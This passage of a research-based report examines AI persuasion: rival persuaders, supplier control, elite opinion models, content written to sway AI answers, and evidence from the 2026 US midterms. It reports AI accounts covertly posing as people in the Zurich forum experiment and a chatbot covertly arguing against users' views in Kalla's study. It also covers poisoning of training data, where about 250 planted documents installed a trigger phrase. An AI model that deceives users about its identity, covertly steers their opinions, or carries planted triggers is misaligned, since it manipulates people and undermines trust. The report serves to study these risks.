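The Zurich experiment showed that AI accounts could take part in a forum for four months while posing as people, which is a precondition for a false crowd. It didn't test false crowds themselves. The 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost always worked alone. We still don't know how much more influence a crowd of such accounts would have than a single one.

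### When both sides have AI

If every campaign uses AI, the effects might cancel out. In economic theory, competition between persuaders can even bring out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their work on rational listeners to several rival persuaders in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017). The earlier courtroom example shows how this works. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminated 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent, and the judge convicted them all because each was 50% likely to be guilty.

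Now suppose a defence lawyer can order more tests. If a test proves that one of the 60 is guilty, that leaves 29 guilty among the other 59. That is just over 49%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor then has a reason to order another test, then the defence does, and so on until the judge knows the truth about everyone.

This result needs demanding conditions:

- Each side can produce any evidence that the other side could.
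- Neither side can invent results or hide them.
- The listener receives all the evidence and understands it.
- The rivals really do want opposite things. Two gambling companies compete for customers, but neither wants to dwell on the odds.

AI helps with the first condition because it lets a poorly funded campaign do capable research and advocacy. It does not help with the fourth, and it may make the second harder to meet because listeners are bad at noticing when an AI's claims are false.

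The third condition fails most often outside a courtroom. Suppose AI persuaders on each side of an issue can move listeners by 13 points, about the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If half the population hears only one side and half hears only the other, average opinion doesn't change, but the two halves end up 26 points further apart. Opinion polls that report only averages would show no change, as if the campaigns had cancelled out.

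The timing of opposing messages also matters. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman study frames, ways of presenting an issue that stress some considerations over others. A rally by an extremist group, for instance, can be presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. In experiments published in 2007, they found that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it, and that competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it. In 2010 they reported that opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

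For example, suppose two equally good persuaders each shift opinion by 10 points in opposite directions, and 40% of the effect survives after a month, roughly as in the *Science* experiments. If they speak a month apart, only 4 points of the first shift remain when the second persuader speaks, so opinion ends up 6 points toward the second persuader's side. An assistant that people consult just before they vote would often be the last speaker.

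Truthful persuaders may have other disadvantages. Klincewicz and colleagues mention "Brandolini's law", the half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The rule describes human effort, and an AI can write a rebuttal about as easily as another AI can write a falsehood. But Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why well-meaning swarms might lose to malicious ones. Posts that provoke outrage and fear tend to spread further than careful ones, and honest groups won't pose as other people. A flood of corrections could also drown out human voices, so Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive AI accounts only with clear labels, under independent oversight, and in response to a verified attack.

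Rivalry between AIs is therefore most likely to inform people who hear both sides together, as they did in the debate experiments. It is least likely to help when each side reaches a separate audience, as already happens in much political communication.

### Who controls the persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the outcome of contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most capable AI, so that a campaign with the better system beats one with the stronger argument. Giving everyone the same access would remove that advantage, but the company that supplies the system would still have its power.

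Suppose two campaigns use the same model on the same terms. The model shifts the first campaign's listeners by 10 points. It shifts the second's by an average of only 8, because it hedges or declines in a fifth of conversations, where its developer regards that side's claims as harmful. Both campaigns might overlook this 2-point difference. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it had been asked to promote. Most people would welcome that, but a developer can use the same kind of control on questions where reasonable people disagree. A supplier might also see both campaigns' instructions, learn from both sets of conversations and keep a stronger model for itself.

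Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if people come to learn about the world mainly through AI systems, whoever can alter those systems will have a means of influence that has never existed before. This is because it's much easier to change many copies of a model than many people or institutions. A newspaper owner who wants to change the paper's line has to deal with editors and reporters, some of whom may resign or complain in public.

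Open models limit this power, since anyone can run and modify them. In the *Science* experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o after extra training. Suppliers will have the most power if the best closed models stay well ahead of open ones and the difference matters to listeners. Among commercial models in those experiments, size predicted persuasiveness poorly, which suggests that more capable models may not always be more persuasive.

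Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what a ruling elite would do if AI made public opinion cheap to change. The elite chooses between two policies and needs a majority to enact the one it prefers. Its preference may change with circumstances. It can pay to shift public support, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Polarisation here means how evenly opinion is split, not how much the two sides dislike each other.

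With one elite, the model predicts a pull towards an even split. Suppose getting the right policy is worth 1 unit, shifting support by a fraction x of the population costs 10x², and 70% of people support the policy the elite wants now. There is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next period, and it would then have to bring support down from 70% to 50%, at a cost of 0.4. If it does nothing today, its expected cost is 0.2. If it moves support to q today, its total expected cost is

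10 × (0.7 − q)² + 0.5 × 10 × (q − 0.5)²

assuming that it cares equally about both periods. This is lowest, at about 0.13, when q is about 63%. So the elite pays to weaken support for its own policy, because a divided public is easier to turn around later. Kunievsky shows that the elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that cheaper persuasion makes it approach one faster.

A lone elite that starts with 70% support would divide the public, but a rival can lead it to unite the public instead. Suppose a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, takes power next period. If support stayed at 70%, the rival could overturn the majority, because the cost of 0.4 is less than the policy is worth. The first elite does better to raise support to about 82%, where overturning the majority would cost the rival a full unit. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

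Very cheap persuasion removes this protection. If the cost falls below 4x², the rival can move even a unanimous public to an even split for less than 1 unit, so no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, opinion returns to an even split when costs are low.

The results depend on elites changing which policy they want. An elite that always wanted the same policy would gain nothing from dividing its own supporters. The model also assumes that persuasion works if someone spends enough, and that only the party in power can persuade. Past campaigns give reason to doubt both assumptions, since large, lasting shifts in opinion are rare and rivals usually campaign at the same time. The model is most useful as a warning that knowing both sides have cheap persuasion isn't enough to predict its effect, which can also depend on how cheap it becomes and on who expects to govern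 next.

### Text written for machines

As more people get answers from AI assistants, persuaders have a reason to write for the assistants. A developer may include their text in training data, or an assistant may find it in a web search while answering a question. Either way, one successful page could influence many people who never see it.

Schroeder and colleagues cite the "Pravda" network, which republishes pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI models. Hundreds of copies can make one source look like many in the collected text.

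Tests disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Some of its prompts were leading questions, and others imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of answers and links to the network in 8%. The links mostly appeared on obscure topics that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in available information, and that the network had not systematically changed the chatbots' answers.

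If that is right, content aimed at machines works much like persuasion aimed at people, and has the most effect where the audience has the least information. It would have little effect on an assistant's answers about a famous politician, and more on its answers about a village mayor or a rumour that began this morning. Reliable publishers could fill some of these gaps, though many put their articles behind paywalls or block the software that collects text.

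Influencing a model through its training data may take surprisingly little text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase. Larger models, trained on far more text, needed no more documents than small ones. But the models had no other reason to associate that phrase with anything. Changing what a model says about a war, which thousands of other documents describe, is probably much harder, and the experiment didn't attempt it.

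Companies have a commercial interest in influencing AI-generated answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in those answers. Alexander Wan and colleagues found in 2024 that models judging conflicting web pages relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone. Aggarwal and colleagues measured only visibility, and a page can be prominent in an answer without deciding its conclusion. Wan and colleagues' result is more worrying for accuracy because it suggests that models can overlook signs of reliability that careful readers look for.

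### Could ideas evolve faster?

People change stories as they pass them on, and the versions that spread best survive. Forethought argues that this process will probably speed up as AI systems generate and relay more of what people read, and that attention-grabbing ideas could increasingly displace true ones.

Suppose the ratio of a catchy but false version of a story to the accurate version grows by 10% with each round of retelling. If the false version starts as 1% of what is circulating, it will take about 48 rounds to reach half. That is seven weeks at one round a day, long enough for journalists to investigate and publish a correction, but two days at one round an hour.

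That calculation assumes that machines do the retelling. If a story spreads only when people choose to share it, human reading time still limits the pace, however fast an AI can write new versions. AI systems might also slow the evolution of ideas, because models from different companies tend to edit posts in similar directions, which could remove the unusual versions that selection acts on. Corrections could speed up along with falsehoods, though Forethought expects institutions to adapt at human speed.

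Early AI errors could last because some of the text that models produce ends up in the training data of later models, which may repeat its mistakes. Forethought thinks the same process could favour accuracy if early systems are reliable, so small differences at the start might matter a good deal.

Nearly all of this is argument rather than measurement. Klincewicz and colleagues cite a report that News Corp Australia was using generative AI to produce 3,000 local stories a week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. These findings measure how much text AI produces, not how quickly ideas change or whether false ones are spreading more. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same claims through many retellings, record which steps involved an AI, and compare the results with similar claims that only people passed on.

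## Has AI persuasion changed beliefs outside experiments?

No one has yet shown that AI persuasion has changed beliefs on a large scale outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds this puzzling. He argues that if AI out-persuades professionals in studies, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it, there should be signs of it working by now, but he can't find them in elections or on social media.

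His explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer for a long conversation, whereas a canvasser first has to keep someone from closing the door. Participants also tend to trust what the AI tells them and probably don't hold very firm views on the subject.

There is plenty of evidence on whether campaigns use AI, some on whether people see its output or talk to it, and very little on whether anyone changes their mind as a result.

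### The American midterms of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers released a video of his opponent and other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), one Democratic strategist thought the advertisements failed partly because they were often absurd. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking that one advertisement was clearly fake, but couldn't recall any details of it.

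The spending shows that campaigns used AI a good deal, but it is poor evidence of how well AI persuades. An AI-made video is still a political advertisement that makes one case to everybody, and experience with human advertising already predicts that it will have little effect. The large effects in experiments came from conversation. Strategists' opinions are also weak evidence, since David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues reported in 2024 that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public.

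A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. The campaign mostly failed to start conversations, and the figures don't show whether the people who stayed changed their opinions.

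Tadepalli's broadest evidence is that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that AI persuasion would have caused a late swing that the polls partly missed, so Republicans, who did most of the AI advertising, should have beaten their polls. This counts against a large late swing caused by AI, but it is only weak evidence against earlier or smaller effects. If AI had changed minds in September, the October polls would already have included the change. A four-point error with other causes could also hide a half-point gain for Republicans.

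Many voters consulted AI on their own initiative. In surveys, 8% to 40% of American adults say they have used it for election information, depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. About 65% say they see AI summaries in search engines at least sometimes.

In the last days before the election, CITP also had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same questions, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer on a seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

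These results are preliminary, and the audit measured answers, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. If the slant does have an effect, it probably makes Democrats and Republicans slightly firmer in their existing loyalties, which would barely change the result of an election.

Candidates have begun trying to influence what chatbots say about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool that the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built to track what chatbots say about candidates. A candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots didn't treat his race as a real election, so he arranged profiles on the reference site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents. A chatbot's answer could matter a great deal in such a race, because many voters will know nothing else about the candidates.

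### Operations that developers have shut down

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used its models, many of them run from Russia, China and Iran. The first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (campaigns that provoke a government response or violence). None scored above 2, so none had reached much of a real audience. Tadepalli adds that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

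The Breakout Scale measures how far posts travel, so a low score is good evidence of low exposure. But it would also give a low score to an operation that built relationships with a few thousand people. In 2025 Anthropic described an operator who used Claude to decide when about 100 fake political accounts should comment, like or share. The accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, and the operator seemed to prefer steady engagement to viral posts. Anthropic could see what the accounts did, but not whether they changed anyone's opinion. The documents from GoLaxy also show plans but not effects.

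Developers can report only the operations they catch. Olejnik argues in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that professional operators would run open models on their own machines, because a commercial provider can detect them and cut them off. If he is right, threat reports mostly describe the less careful operators. Other groups also look for fake accounts. Tadepalli cites the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and found hundreds of accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is only his impression.

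### From one conversation to a whole population

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit both harmful uses of persuasive AI and good ones, such as helping people quit smoking.

A simple calculation shows how much they matter. The average shift in a population is

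r × e × d × s

where r is the share of people the persuader reaches, e is the share of those who engage in a conversation, d is the average shift per conversation in points, and s is the share of that shift that lasts. Scarce attention lowers r and e, and settled views lower d.

The best public figure for e comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. If a conversation requires at least two messages, e is about 0.9%.

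Suppose each of those conversations had the effect that AI had in the contests with expert persuaders, 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points some months later. The average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be

(73/8,253) × 12.9 ≈ 0.11 points

immediately, and about 0.02 points later. If the advertisement reached only half of the population, both figures would halve.

The same method gives very different answers when more people talk to the AI:

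| Who has a persuasive conversation | Share | Shift at first (points) | Shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answer the paid advertisement | 0.9% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Voters who reply to a campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Adults who use AI for election information, lowest survey | 8% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| The same, highest survey | 40% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Everybody | 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

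The last three rows assume the assistant argues for one side as hard as the AI in the experiments did, which no popular assistant is known to do. They also use an effect measured on British policy proposals. For an American presidential race, where d was 2 or 3 points, every figure in the table would be about a fifth as large.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the people who engage are as persuadable as the people in experiments. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific, a paid survey panel, seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The true average for the advertisement is therefore probably below 0.11 points.

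### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues asked whether a campaign would do better to buy chatbot conversations or ordinary advertising. They first compared them in two survey experiments where everyone received the message. In one, people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher, each arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

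These chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation and followed instructions based on canvassers' training materials. The later experiments found that AI is most persuasive when it gives many facts and writes much more text, so a current chatbot with better instructions would probably be more persuasive than the advertisements.

To estimate costs, Chen and colleagues divided the price of each person's attention by the chance of a lasting change of mind:

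| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The third column shows the adjustment for real-world conditions. People in a survey have to watch the whole video and know they should pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive in a real YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% because real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to be overconfident. For the chatbots, they assumed all of the effect would survive.

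Simon cites these estimates as a sign that AI has made persuasion cheap, but the chatbots' advantage depends on that choice. If an advertisement keeps a share k of its survey effect, each persuaded voter costs

0.05/(0.05 × k) = 1/k dollars

which is $100 when k is 1% and about $7 when it is 14%. Advertising beats even the cheapest chatbot method once k is above about 2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they made a pessimistic assumption about advertising and an optimistic one about chatbots. On the median expert's view, chatbots would be several times more expensive.

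Chatbot conversations are also hard to buy in large numbers. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would change about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would change about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots don't yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people use them.

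### When people already talk to the assistant

Among users of a popular assistant, r and e are already high. The main limit is how often conversations turn to the subject that matters to the company behind the assistant, or to someone who has tampered with it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

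Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that a slanted assistant gradually persuades its users. Someone who asks for recipes and spreadsheet help may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, so repeated use may not expose them to the assistant's slant on it.

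The covert effect is still about seven times the average shift calculated for people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, and it didn't require recruiting people one at a time. An assistant with 100 million users could in principle shift the answers of about a million of them on such a policy. A real campaign would probably shift fewer, because Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, while a campaign for one side could only convert its opponents.

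The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The margin of error would then probably be around 0.05 standard deviations, even after adjusting for people's earlier answers, so the true effect could be zero, or it could be more than twice the estimate.

Kalla's chatbot waited for the topic to come up. An assistant could instead raise it unprompted, or slant a daily news summary that a user requested. Either would create more chances to persuade, but users might notice and stop using the assistant. Nobody has published a test of either approach over months.

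### What the lack of evidence can rule out

If AI were moving whole electorates by 10 points, election results would look very strange, and they don't. The lack of evidence says much less about small effects. Suppose researchers compared voters who had been exposed to an AI campaign with a control group, in a race that was close to even. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ in the vote share, they would need about

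3.92/δ²

people in each group. For a 1-point effect (δ = 0.01) that is about 39,000 people, and for a tenth of a point it is nearly 4 million. Real elections don't come with randomised control groups, so detecting an effect in ordinary results is harder still.

Conversations with an AI are also private. Journalists and opponents can see a campaign's misleading advertisement and object to it. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that watchdogs can't track what a chatbot tells someone, because only that person sees it. The company that runs the chatbot may keep records, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to share. CITP's method of having volunteers put questions to their own accounts solves part of this problem. It shows how an assistant answers a set question, but not what people discuss with it outside the study.

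Campaigns have also started using AI only recently. The first results showing that AI could beat expert persuaders appeared in June 2026, five months before the midterms. Republican strategists told KPBS that campaigns were still learning to use AI, so their slow adoption isn't strong evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work.

Even people who know these limitations disagree about how to weigh experiments against the lack of visible effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to what has happened outside experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional persuader. Part of the apparent conflict with the experiments comes from Linch's broader definition of persuasion, which also includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. An AI could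 be mediocre at all three and still win a 15-minute argument.

Linch also suggests that experiments understate what AI can do, because researchers who follow ethical rules can't measure how much more persuasive AI is when it lies about who it is. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from r/ChangeMyView. The covert accounts in the Zurich experiment, which lied about who they were, reportedly reached the 98th percentile of real users on the same forum. But the two percentiles aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's comes from ratings of quality and Zurich's from awards for changing someone's view. The Zurich result is also unreviewed.

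Olejnik expects the largest shifts on issues that get little public attention. Those issues are a sensible place to look because a local ballot measure, for example, has few competing messages, and a study could detect an effect of several points with only a few thousand voters.

### Who is looking for a change

Some developers test their models for persuasion before release, but they disagree about how much it matters. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, made persuasion one of four risks the company tracked. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk. Chen and colleagues point out that this was mainly because raters thought the model's messages were persuasive. Judgments like these rarely match how much messages change opinions.

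In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Those investigations look for people who misuse the product, so they wouldn't reveal whether ordinary answers were gradually shifting opinion.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the capability levels at which models need stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's researchers developed tests for this with human participants in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

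Tests on people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use simulated people instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes conversations in which a model tries to change the opinion of a "voter" played by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly every model succeeded more than half the time. But Moore and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary language models are poor substitutes for human listeners, so a high score on such a test may mostly reflect how easily the simulated voter is persuaded.

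European rules require developers of the most capable models to consider manipulation as a risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories agree to assess, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which allowed the European Commission to enforce those duties from August 2026.

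Most of these checks focus on d, the effect of a single conversation. Influence outside experiments could grow even if d does not, if more people ask assistants about politics or if assistants start raising the subject themselves. Signatories to the EU code are also asked to monitor their models after release. To detect such growth, companies would have to measure how often political conversations happen and the political slant of the answers, and let outside researchers check the figures.
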